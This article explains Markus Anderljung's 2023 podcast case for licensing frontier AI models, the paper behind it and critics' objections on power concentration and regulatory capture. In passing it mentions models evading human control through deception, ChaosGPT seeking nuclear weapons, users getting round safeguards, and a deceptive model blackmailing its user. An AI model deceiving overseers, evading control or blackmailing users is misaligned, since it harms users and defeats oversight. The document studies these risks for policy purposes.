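# Markus Anderljung on the 80,000 Hours Podcast: the 2023 case for licensing frontier AI models

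## The interview and the paper behind it

On 10 July 2023 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released episode 156, an interview with the policy researcher Markus Anderljung about how governments should regulate the most capable AI models. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the podcast's hosts, talked with Anderljung for a little over two hours, mostly about a paper he and many co-authors had published four days earlier. He mainly wanted governments to ensure that nobody built the next generation or two of these models without regulation, ideally through licences.

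Anderljung was then head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that started inside the University of Oxford and later left it. He had previously been its deputy director, and he spent much of 2022 on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office, advising on Britain's approach to AI regulation. He described his team's job as working out what powerful actors, chiefly the American, British and EU authorities and the leading AI companies, should do about advanced AI. The advice ranged from broad recommendations to small changes in what an organisation already planned to do.

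The last eight minutes of the episode are career advice. Anderljung encouraged people early in their careers to go into government, which often lacked staff who understood the technology, and to build skills specific to AI policy rather than general credentials. He thought the years of preparation were over ("it feels like it's go time") and said he would gladly trade an hour from two years earlier for an hour now.

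*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is a white paper that describes why the most capable models pose an unusual problem for regulators and what a system of rules for them might contain. Anderljung told Rodriguez that it had 26 authors, but the published version lists 24, six of them lead authors. The 24 came from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, several universities, think tanks and a law firm. Seven gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, so people at companies that the rules would bind helped draft the proposal.

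When Anderljung and colleagues released the paper on 6 July 2023, they attached a note explaining that contributions ranged from writing to giving detailed feedback and attending a workshop on a draft. An author did not necessarily endorse every claim, and an author's employer did not necessarily endorse any. Anderljung also warned listeners that he would add opinions that some co-authors would dispute. The clearest example is licensing. The paper lists it among several options, and he was more confident in it than some co-authors were.

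### The setting in mid-2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The following January, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) wrote that ChatGPT had set off huge investment by technology companies and alerted policymakers to possible harms. Their essay, *Frontier AI Regulation*, has the same main title as the paper.

By the time of the interview, policymakers in Washington were already discussing licensing. According to The Washington Times (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some level of capability. Several senators at that hearing, including Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a new federal agency to monitor and license AI, according to the law firm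 Pillsbury. Anderljung mentioned Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as executives who were openly asking for regulation. He called this "a crazy situation to be in", or at least a very unusual one, and he knew that many people distrusted the request.

The European Union was further along, though its AI Act, proposed by the European Commission in 2021, was still under negotiation. In May 2023 two parliamentary committees backed a revised text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The changes included separate rules for general-purpose AI and for models like GPT, according to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (law firm K&L Gates, *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). That vote opened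 talks with the Commission and the Council, where the member states' governments sit.

Anderljung told Rodriguez that policy had gone better over the previous six months than he had expected. More people than he had predicted now believed AI systems mattered, even if they could not say exactly how. They were also starting to appreciate how poorly anyone understood these systems or how to make them do what their developers wanted. He thought the second realisation was a really important part of getting the problem right.

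But his main worry was that the same excitement had persuaded more people to build AI. He expected Google and Microsoft to be "at each other's throats", competing to make impressive products. He thought that over those six months AI had come to look less like research and more like product development for large technology companies. He expected more money to come in, and thought progress might be too fast for governments that had only just begun to pay attention.

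### Why he did not trust competition

That worry rests on a general argument about competition, which Anderljung made near the start of the interview when Rodriguez asked why AI needed governing. Competition limits what competitors can do, because those who don't do what it takes to win fall behind. Whether this is good for everyone else depends on what winning requires.

His example of a good case was the Industrial Revolution, when a state that wanted to keep up with its rivals probably had to educate its people, give them jobs and give women the vote. On his account, the pressure to compete was therefore roughly aligned with the welfare of the population. He doubted that AI would work this way. An organisation or country that wants power from AI has reason to develop new systems very fast, even when it does not quite know what they will do. It also has reason to use them more than it otherwise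 would and, over time, to hand them more tasks and responsibilities.

Anderljung expected that if nobody intervened, developers would keep releasing more capable systems, some able to carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people. Developers would often discover these abilities only after release. Because nobody knew how to control such systems reliably, some harm would come from accidents and some from deliberate misuse.

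The historical half of this argument has little support. Anderljung said only a couple of sentences about the Industrial Revolution, prefaced with "it seems to me", and Rodriguez noted that industrial competition had bad results too. When she asked why AI should be different, he first conceded that to some extent nobody knows. But his conclusion depends less on the history than on whether the conduct that wins in AI differs from the conduct that keeps other people safe. Moving fast with poorly understood systems is a plausible example of conduct that could help someone win while putting others at risk.

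Later in the conversation, Anderljung guessed that customers' preference for products they can trust would give companies a real but insufficient financial incentive to make their products safe. He thought that outside testing could win a company customers, and that news stories about badly behaved chatbots would put some parents off.

Anderljung was most worried about competition between countries. When Rodriguez raised the common view that the United States was in a race with China, he replied that states have no higher power to appeal to for help in not fighting each other. A national regulator can hold Google and Microsoft to the same minimum standard, so that neither falls behind the other by meeting it, but it can't bind a foreign government. The 2023 paper mostly leaves this problem open, listing international cooperation among the matters that still needed work.

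### How the problem became concrete

Rodriguez told Anderljung she had long had the impression that many people took the danger from AI seriously but nobody had a policy ready to enact. He thought this had become much less true. More people now worked on such questions full time, and governments had begun to act, which made the work easier. An adviser could now ask what a good version of an existing plan would look like, rather than search through everything a government could conceivably do about AI.

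He put more weight on a technical development, researchers' discovery of scaling laws. These are regular relationships between the resources that go into training a model and how well it performs. The central resource is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out during training. Researchers measure performance by loss, roughly the model's error rate on its training task, which for a language model is predicting the next piece of text. As developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), loss falls quite smoothly.

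If this pattern holds, the most capable systems will come from organisations that can afford enormous training runs, and a regulator can find those organisations. Anderljung said that there were only a handful of them, and that the world knew who they were and roughly what techniques they would use. He said companies released fewer than a dozen frontier systems a year. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars each. Anderljung and Korinek cited an analysis in which the compute behind notable AI systems grew 4.2-fold a year.

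For a regulator, it is enough that the most capable models at any given time are among those that used the most compute, even if scaling does not continue at that pace. Anderljung and his co-authors expected this to remain true if growth in compute slowed, because the best algorithms would probably be the ones that could use a lot of compute. He told Rodriguez that he could be wrong about many details but would be surprised to be wrong about that.

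Still, the authors listed this assumption among those that needed more scrutiny. If millions of people became able to build a highly capable model, they wrote, rules aimed at a few developers would be much less effective. Governments might then have to put more effort into regulating how people use such models and protecting society against dangerous uses.

### What counts as a frontier model

The paper's definitions start from the foundation model, a model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many different tasks. The systems behind ChatGPT are examples. A frontier model, in the paper's sense, is a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The authors' examples of such capabilities are:

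- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to individuals, with little instruction from the user;
- offensive cyber capabilities of an unprecedented kind that could cause catastrophic harm;
- evading human control through deception.

The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. A program that searches only for toxic molecules is not a frontier model, because its developer can foresee the harm and a more specific law can deal with it. Anderljung focused on broad models partly because he expected a few of them to carry much of the risk, with most other AI products built on top of them. He also expected lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI in particular industries without prompting. Such rules would tend to miss an unforeseen dangerous ability in a general-purpose model.

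The definition uses the word "could" because several of the proposed safeguards apply before or during training, when there is no finished model to test. The authors knew of no rigorous way to predict from a training plan whether the resulting model would be dangerous, so a rule that covered only models already shown to be dangerous would come too late for those safeguards. They did not think that the models of 2023 had shown capabilities of this severity, but they thought regulators would be prudent to assume that the next generation might qualify. The rules would also cover some models that turn out to be harmless, and the authors accepted that this would probably be true under any definition.

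Some co-authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, rather than define it by danger. This could cover, for instance, any model that uses more training compute than the systems already on the market. A regulator could apply that test without first judging how dangerous a model might be. In the interview, Anderljung informally described frontier models as broadly capable models that often do things other systems cannot, which is close to this capability-based definition.

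Either way, a regulator needs a test it can apply before training begins. The paper's example is a threshold of 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a training run) in total over the whole run. In 2023 that was perhaps more than any developer had used on a single model, and the authors estimated that the compute alone would cost around $100 million or more.

A training compute threshold is simple and objective, and developers plan large training runs carefully enough to know in advance whether they will cross it. Anyone who can pay for that much compute can probably also afford to comply with the rules. The threshold's main weakness is that algorithms improve. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, a model trained with half the threshold amount will be as capable as one that used to sit exactly on the threshold, but the law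 will not cover it. The authors suggested that the threshold could fall over time according to a formula, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation.

A second gap was that a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and publish it, and someone else could then train it past the threshold. As a possible answer, the authors proposed light requirements on the open release of models with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. They also floated a blanket exemption for every model below 10^26 FLOP, so that small companies and academics would have no doubt about whether the law applied to them, but a legislature could not adopt both ideas as they stand.

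The authors acknowledged that their definition was "lacking in sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes". They considered alternatives but made no definite recommendation. Anderljung and Korinek explained the underlying difficulty in their 2024 essay: compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are only a proxy for the risk it poses.

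## Anderljung's case for licensing frontier models

Anderljung's case for licences starts from the claim that developers don't know in advance what their models will be able to do. This makes a rough proxy such as training compute more important. He added that safeguards on released models often fail and that models spread quickly. He concluded that governments have to act before release.

### Unexpected capabilities

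A developer can forecast a larger model's loss quite well, but not which skills the model will have. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Anderljung gave the example of arithmetic. Language models tended to be very bad at problems such as multiplying two three-digit numbers until, at some larger scale, their accuracy suddenly jumped.

The usual intuition, he said, is that a model starts by guessing. It may learn that the sum of two four-digit numbers has four or five digits and fill in the digits more or less at random, which almost never gives the right answer. At some point it learns a way to do the sum, and its score jumps. Anderljung and colleagues report similar jumps in unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They worry that a dangerous skill could emerge in the same way.

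Other abilities become known only after release. Anderljung mentioned an old puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People often say that the ball costs 10 cents, and language models did too, but the right answer is 5 cents. Models did much better on many problems of this kind when users asked them to reason step by step, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. According to Anderljung and Korinek, researchers discovered how well this worked nine months after GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, became widely available to them.

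New prompts, tools or further training can make a model more capable after its release. The 2023 paper calls these changes post-deployment enhancements. One of Anderljung's examples was AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 break a goal into steps, criticise its own plan and then act. Somebody told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It searched for the most powerful weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a huge nuclear bomb, and kept looking it up. Anderljung thought these programs were unimpressive but would probably work in future. Two years later, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) described software agents that could edit a project's files, test the result and go back to improve the code.

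The claim about sudden jumps was already in dispute in 2023. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps come mostly from how people score the tasks. Suppose a six-digit answer counts only if every digit is right, and the model's chance of getting each digit right doesn't depend on the others. If that chance rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises much more sharply, from under 2% to 53%.

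Anderljung and colleagues reply in an appendix that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes or whether a mathematical answer is right. A gradual measure might still help with forecasting, but researchers often don't know beforehand which one to choose. For instance, it isn't obvious whether a wrong answer is "less wrong" when it is numerically close or when it contains only one mistaken step.

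This is a reasonable answer for a regulator, who needs to know in advance what a model will be able to do and gets little help from a smooth curve drawn afterwards. But this part of the case would be weaker if researchers found gradual measures that reliably predicted dangerous abilities. The dispute doesn't affect abilities that users discover after release, such as the gains from step-by-step prompting.

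### Failing safeguards and the spread of models

If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to prevent harm from it. Some harm could be accidental, because developers cannot specify exactly what they want a model to do or ensure that it does so. Anderljung also mentioned that a model might be deceptive and have its own reasons to use such an ability.

Deliberate misuse is also hard to stop. Developers kept patching the ways around their models' instructions, and users kept finding new ones. This is partly because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it. A security researcher and a criminal may both ask for an example of a deceptive email, and the model can't distinguish between them. Developers also don't know everything a model can do, so their safeguards would have to work against abilities that nobody has noticed yet.

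Models also proliferate: they or their capabilities spread through open release, imitation or theft. Running a finished model costs far less than creating one, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. Anderljung and colleagues give several examples of how fast this had happened:

- Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and shared the trained parameters only with researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, users had posted the parameters on multiple websites.
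- About three months after ChatGPT came out, Stanford researchers tried to recreate it for less than $600 by training LLaMA on the output of another OpenAI model. They called the result Alpaca.
- DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, in November 2020. Two years later another group released OpenFold, an open version with similar capabilities.

The LLaMA leak is the clearest case, since people obtained the model itself. Alpaca imitated a larger model, and the authors note that later research suggests imitation doesn't match the larger model's capabilities. They also say their examples are not necessarily typical and some may be harmless or even beneficial.

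In 2023, Anderljung estimated that open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, were roughly two years behind the most capable systems. He knew of no AI model that had been stolen, but he expected many more attempts as models became more useful and governments took more interest in them.

The three problems are worse in combination. A developer might release a model with safeguards and only later learn that it has a dangerous ability the safeguards don't cover. By then people may have copies the developer can't get back. A law on how hospitals or banks may use AI would do little about this, because criminals and hostile governments would ignore it. Anderljung concluded that regulation has to start earlier, while a company is still deciding what to train and release.

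This reasoning is strongest for models whose parameters other people already have. Anderljung pointed out that a developer that keeps a model on its own servers and sells access can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. But a thief could still take the model before release, and a company could still do harm by using it internally.

Anderljung meant licensing to complement rules on use, not replace them. He and Korinek describe aviation as an example of how to regulate at several stages. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover who can fly it, how to maintain it and where it can land.

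### From standards to licences

The proposed regime has three building blocks: safety standards, visibility for regulators and a way to make companies comply.

A safety standard sets out good practice in detail. Technical bodies usually write standards, and a law can then make them binding. Anderljung explained that laws tend to contain phrases that somebody has to make specific. His example was the draft EU AI Act's requirement that data be "sufficiently representative", which depends on what the product is for. Companies often agree on standards before any law exists and follow them voluntarily. Standards for frontier models were only beginning to appear in 2023, and "Frontier AI Regulation" called for governments to put money and talent into developing them.

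Visibility means some part of government knows what frontier developers are doing. Anderljung suggested that developers could tell the government in advance which systems they planned to build and release. The paper adds audits and protection for whistleblowers. It also warns that regulators would have to guard the information they collect, because it would be valuable to adversaries.

Anderljung expected voluntary measures to help with compliance but thought competition would undermine them. A government could make the standards mandatory and let a supervisory authority investigate and fine companies that broke them, as in most industries. But the penalty comes after the offence, which may be the release of a model that nobody can recall, whereas a licence requires the company to get permission first.

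Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that his favourite regime would have up to three kinds of licence:

- **Developer licence.** A company would need one to develop frontier models at all, much as a bank needs a licence to operate.
- **Deployment licence.** A licensed developer would also need permission to release each frontier model, as a drug company does before it sells a new medicine.
- **Training licence.** The developer would probably need permission to train each new model too, though he was less certain about this one.

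He expected applications to work roughly as they do for new aircraft. The manufacturer gives the FAA extensive documents to show that it has met the requirements. Before it decides, the regulator can consult experts, set up a committee or send in independent people to check. AI companies with a licence would also have to accept continuing oversight. Bank regulators can demand almost any document they want, and at some large banks a regulator's employee sits in on certain meetings.

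The paper gives several reasons to license development as well as release. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies also use models internally and test them on small groups, so the line between development and deployment is blurry. American law has precedents for this. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

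A licence binds only those who apply for one, so Anderljung also wanted cloud companies to check whether their largest customers had a licence or needed one.

Rodriguez asked whether all this was too much for software. Anderljung replied that it depends on what you compare AI with. He thought releasing a frontier model was a bigger decision than putting a new plane in the sky or a new power plant on the grid, both of which need approval.

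The comparison shows that governments often require permission in advance for dangerous activities, but not that an AI regulator would know what to check. Anderljung admitted that "to some extent we just don't know what the requirements should be", and he expected to get some of them wrong and update them.

Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious in the paper, where licensing is only one option. They thought it would be justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and that it could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023. In the interview, Anderljung leaned towards licensing without setting these conditions. In a post for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank where co-author Jess Whittlestone worked, the writer also thought that frontier development would probably need some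 form of licensing.

### What a developer would have to do

The requirements for a licence would come from the safety standards. Anderljung and his co-authors proposed four to begin with.

Developers would assess a model's risks before releasing it. The assessment would include dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do specified harmful things, and tests of how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. It should count only the danger the model adds. If instructions for making a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little danger. Because training can take several months, the paper also suggests testing partway through, in case a dangerous ability appears before the end.

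People outside the company would then examine the model, and perhaps how the company makes decisions. Anderljung thought the stakes were too high to leave these judgements to the developer. He said that about 50 outside testers had spent six months trying to get GPT-4 to misbehave, and he expected an effort of that size to be "woefully inadequate" for more capable systems. The paper says testers need enough expertise, access, money and time, because a shallow audit could make people feel safer than they are.

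These practices already had wide support among specialists. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 98% agreed at least somewhat that leading AI labs should assess risks before deployment, and 98% said the same about outside audits and testing. Anderljung's proposal that companies should need a government's permission to go ahead was more contentious.

Developers would also have to act on what they found. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four tiers of assessed risk, with a biology example for each:

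| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions and some secondary-school ones | Release it with no extra restrictions under frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads and summarises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Monitor it closely and keep its parameters away from high-risk parties |
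| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it only with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on further training |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pathogen able to cause a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | Don't release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

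The knowledge that makes the vaccine assistant useful also makes it dangerous, which shows why a simple yes or no to release is often not enough. Anderljung expected most frontier models to need conditions on their release. Sometimes the developer might also have to give other people tools to protect themselves, such as a program that detects text from the model.

A model in the uncertain tier could move to the lowest one if, say, 12 months of monitoring produced no clear evidence of severe risk. The scheme depends on putting models in the right tier, but tests can miss dangerous abilities.

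That is one reason for the last requirement, monitoring after release. The authors suggest repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment about every three months and before any large update. Developers would watch how customers built on their models and should be able to withdraw a model at short notice. The need to be able to withdraw a model gives developers a reason not to publish its parameters until that looks safe enough.

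### A limit on how fast models can grow

Anderljung also raised the idea of limiting how much larger a new model could be than the one before. He worried about a jump of 100 or 1,000 times in compute, "because who knows what would happen". Rodriguez suggested a fixed increase each year. Anderljung preferred to tie the limit to safety, so that a developer could train a model up to some multiple of the size of the last one shown to be safe enough.

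The paper includes a similar rule among practices that might later become standards. The rule would limit how much more compute a new model could use than the most compute-intensive model known to be safe, adjusting for better algorithms. For example, if the limit were tenfold and the safe model had used 10^25 FLOP, the next could use up to 10^26. If algorithms had become twice as efficient in the meantime, the limit would be 5 × 10^25.

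Neither Anderljung nor the paper settled on a number. Smaller steps would give testers more chances to notice a new ability before it became very strong, but a sudden jump could still happen within a single step. A limit on training compute also wouldn't cover improvements that users make after release.

### The minefield

Anderljung compared the approach to crossing a minefield. Frontier developers walk at the front, and most of the requirements are meant to make sure they find the mines before stepping on them. When they find one, they mark it for the people behind. For example, if a training method produces a model that could help someone make biological weapons, regulation should stop others from building similar models.

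He didn't expect the flags to work forever, because compute gets cheaper, algorithms get more efficient and some people will train models covertly. So he thought society also has to disarm the mines, by which he meant learning to live with capabilities it couldn't previously defend against.

Licensing would therefore mostly give people time to prepare for older models to spread. It would do this by keeping a gap between the tightly controlled models at the frontier and the older ones that anyone can use. Anderljung guessed that if a future GPT-7 were in wide use, it could help defend against much of what people might try to do with GPT-4.

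He thought this would work less well for biological weapons. If a model is good enough to help someone make one, it matters much less that somebody else has a better model. Society would have to rely more on other defences, such as having companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. The paper supports measures like this but doesn't develop them, so the part of the plan that would eventually make such models harmless is also the least worked out.

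### His later work on regulation

Six months after the interview, Anderljung and Korinek again listed licensing as one possible tool and thought the United States would probably need a new federal regulator. For the riskiest systems, they suggested a "safety case" regime, in which a company has to convince the regulator that its system does not pose unacceptable risks. This is close to a licence in substance, since the company has to make its case first. They rejected blocking only models that the regulator had proved unsafe, because companies know far more about the technology than the regulator does.

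In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommended starting mostly with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, under close oversight by regulators and third parties. They said more specific rules could follow as knowledge improved. They assumed that regulators did not yet know enough to write detailed rules but could judge whether a company's practices were adequate. A government could follow this advice with or without licences.

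In 2025, Ritchie and colleagues proposed that Britain give frontier developers legal duties to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft and share relevant information. A regulator with enforcement powers would oversee the developers. Ritchie and colleagues point out that drug companies must show that medicines are safe enough before selling them, but their plan for frontier AI doesn't include a licence.

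That plan looks more like the 2023 paper's supervisory authority than the regime Anderljung described to Rodriguez. He may have changed his mind, but the plan may also reflect the authors' worry that companies would leave a market as small as Britain's if its rules required more than the companies already did. Anderljung is now GovAI's director of policy and research, and he has been a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to GovAI's profile page, *Markus Anderljung*. It is unclear whether he still prefers licences.

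## The case against licensing, and his replies

### Concentrated power

On the day the interview came out, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, published a long critique of the paper. Anderljung and a co-author at OpenAI had given him drafts to review, and the finished paper includes thanks for his feedback. Another co-author, Yo Shavit, helped him strengthen his objections.

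Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself. Like a computer or a pen, it will serve whatever purpose its owner has. A regulator who insists on safety therefore has to give people only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, instead of the model itself. But people inside the company still have the whole model, and they can retrain it, study how it works inside and use it to build the next one faster.

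Howard considered two futures. If AI levels off, licensing would be unnecessary and might give a few companies a protected market, which he thought society could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing would leave it to those companies and to anyone rich enough to train a model or ruthless enough to steal one. So he expected licensing to do the most harm in the case it was meant for.

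A month earlier, the Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) had made a related argument about incumbents in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They warned that if only a handful of companies could build the best models, too much would depend on each one. A security flaw in one model could expose thousands of apps, and a job applicant rejected by one model could lose out at every company that used it. A few developers would also decide what chatbots may talk about, and might sway opinion on a massive scale.

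Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), mostly Stanford lawyers and computer scientists, wrote in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that heavy licensing requirements could in practice ban smaller AI developers. They cited a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.14 billion. That figure gives some idea of how high the barrier could be, but it includes research and development, so it overstates the cost of regulation alone.

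Howard wanted the law to govern uses instead. It would hold people responsible for harm they do with a tool, but usually not the toolmaker. Companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and sometimes pass safety checks first. They would also publish information about how they trained their models, like the nutrition label on food. He would rather secure laboratory machines that could print the DNA of a dangerous pathogen than restrict the world's computers.

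Anderljung and his co-authors conceded that licensing could centralise AI development. He also told 80,000 Hours that regulatory barriers reduce competition, which can reduce innovation and raise prices, and that governments have to weigh this against the risks. In reply to the case for regulating use, he and his co-authors argued that a rule on use may come too late, because abilities appear unexpectedly, safeguards fail and models spread. Howard called this a non sequitur, arguing that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it.

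That is true, but it doesn't mean the law can wait until then, because Howard himself stressed how easily people can copy and share a model.

Some opponents of model-based rules agree with Anderljung on this point. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a model that becomes deceptive will probably do so during training, and that its users will rarely be able to tell. Rules on how people use a model make little sense when the danger is that the model will blackmail its user.

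They also think rules on use can burden far more people. They discuss a 2025 Texas bill that treated hiring as a high-risk use of AI. Under it, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm helped decide who saw the advert.

The paper's reply does less to address Howard's larger worry, about people who have full access lawfully. Anderljung's licensed developers would have to accept continuing oversight, but its purpose is to catch unsafe models. He didn't tell Rodriguez what would stop a company from using a model that works as intended to gain power over its competitors or a government.

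The paper also says it may be prudent not to release the weights of potentially dangerous models openly until developers can show that this is safe. Howard replied that nobody could ever guarantee that, because anyone who has a model can retrain it, so the condition rules out open frontier models altogether. He wanted everyone to have full access, since he expected most people to use it to create and protect. Broad access is more likely to help defenders against software flaws, which they can patch, than against pathogens.

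Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing would delay the spread of frontier models by a few years at most, because training keeps getting cheaper. Anderljung also expected older models to spread, but he wanted society to use those years to prepare. They disagree mainly about whether the extra time justifies the drawbacks of licensing.

### Regulatory capture

Critics also doubted that the rules would keep serving the public, because of the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation in its own interest. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that capture often starts with a gap in expertise. A regulator needs advice from people who understand the industry, and most of them work in it. They may recommend requirements that their own company can meet cheaply and its competitors can't. The regulator also needs staff, and the obvious recruits come from the same companies and may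 share their views. People call this exchange of staff the revolving door.

Guha and colleagues considered licensing especially prone to capture. They cited research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that an American state will license health occupations. Kapoor and Narayanan went further, describing the lobbying for AI licences as capture already under way. They wrote that if it succeeded, companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. Howard pointed out that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

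Anderljung thought these concerns were real but "a bit overblown". Drug companies do profit from rules that newcomers find hard to navigate, he said, but that doesn't make drug regulation a mistake. His test was whether an industry could bend the rules so far that society would be better off without them, and he wasn't sure this had happened often. Some American boards that set electricity prices had filled up with people from the industry, he said, but the public noticed and the boards were reformed or dissolved. He admitted he didn't know this history very well.

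He also suggested several ways to make capture harder:

- People who leave the regulator would have to wait before they could join a company it regulates, and people from industry would have to wait before joining the regulator.
- Many outside groups would take part in an open process, so that a company that pushed for self-serving rules would do so in public.
- Existing regulators for particular industries would enforce some of the requirements, because it is harder to capture many agencies than one.

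These remedies have drawbacks when applied to AI. A waiting period would keep out many of the few people who understand frontier models. Spreading enforcement across agencies fits badly with a single authority that licenses developers. Reform after the fact works for electricity prices because a new board can change them, but a captured AI regulator might approve a model that nobody can recall.

Anderljung's test is also rather lenient, because a government has options between licences and no rules at all. It could adopt reporting duties or audits, which give companies less to gain from capturing the regulator.

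He saw liability as another way to disperse enforcement. A law could let victims sue frontier developers for damages over certain harms from their models. Many people could bring cases in many courts, and a company would find it harder to capture a justice system than a regulator. In Howard's version of liability, the person who misuses the tool usually pays instead of the developer.

Anderljung thought liability had "a really important role to play" but wouldn't be enough on its own. He didn't explain why, but damages, like fines, are paid only after the harm has happened.

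The suspicion of capture was especially strong because AI companies were asking for regulation. Anderljung said companies normally fight regulation "tooth and nail" until they think it is inevitable, then welcome it, perhaps because that makes it easier to influence the details. It looked strange for an industry to ask for rules before it was mature or making billions.

Anderljung said that some leaders of the frontier companies sincerely believed they were building something enormously important and wanted governments to help prevent harm. He conceded that some people in these companies might simply like the idea of regulation that kept others out.

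His evidence was mostly his own conversations with people at the companies. Even if he judged them correctly, sincere people can recommend rules that suit the way their own company works. He also expected Google and Microsoft to gain influence over frontier AI and said it was hard to tell how they would behave, but a licensing system has to work no matter who runs the companies later.

### Acting before the science is ready

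When Rodriguez asked about problems with his approach, Anderljung first said that a government that set requirements while the science was so young might find them hard to change. He mainly feared that standards that made sense in 2023 would be too weak for later risks.

Guha's group doubted that licensing was feasible yet. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short version of their argument, says licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear criteria for who needs a licence, and standards for pre-release tests. Setting these up would take months, if not years.

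According to the longer article, the tests are hard to write because a foundation model has no single purpose, and its developer may not know most of its eventual uses. A crash test, by contrast, imitates the accidents that cars have on real roads. Developers also update their models often, so a regulator would have to decide which changes were big enough to require a new licence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices, already faces this problem. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI. It has begun to approve some future updates in advance, but Guha and colleagues doubt that this approach would transfer easily from narrow medical tools to frontier models.

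They also questioned the evidence for the danger. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had given students without scientific training information on how to cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. This is a fair objection to that study, but it concerns early chatbots and can't show how much later models add to what is already public.

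Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the comparison with medicine in more detail. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use "approval regulation" to mean a system in which the regulator requires tests and can veto the next step based on the results. They list the conditions that make this work for medicines and ask how far frontier AI meets them.

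| What approval relies on | New medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product the regulator can identify | A particular molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools, so it is unclear when it counts as a new product |
| Companies the regulator can identify | A manageable number, with staff who deal with the regulator | Well known so far, but cheaper training could add many more |
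| Harms that people know how to measure | Long experience with side effects such as liver damage | Harms that may have no precedent and no agreed probability |
| Tests the regulator can observe | Registered trials, with outside scientists involved in their design | Tests that developers may not document fully or want to share |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers generally pay only for recognised products | Very large training runs may be visible, but smaller or foreign ones may not be |

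The problem in the third row may be the most serious. In a drug trial, researchers count known side effects in large groups of people, whereas AI testers have to imagine what might go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests done on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices.

Even in medicine, companies don't always do what a regulator demands. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. The same problem could arise under Anderljung's plan, since he wanted developers to keep assessing models after release.

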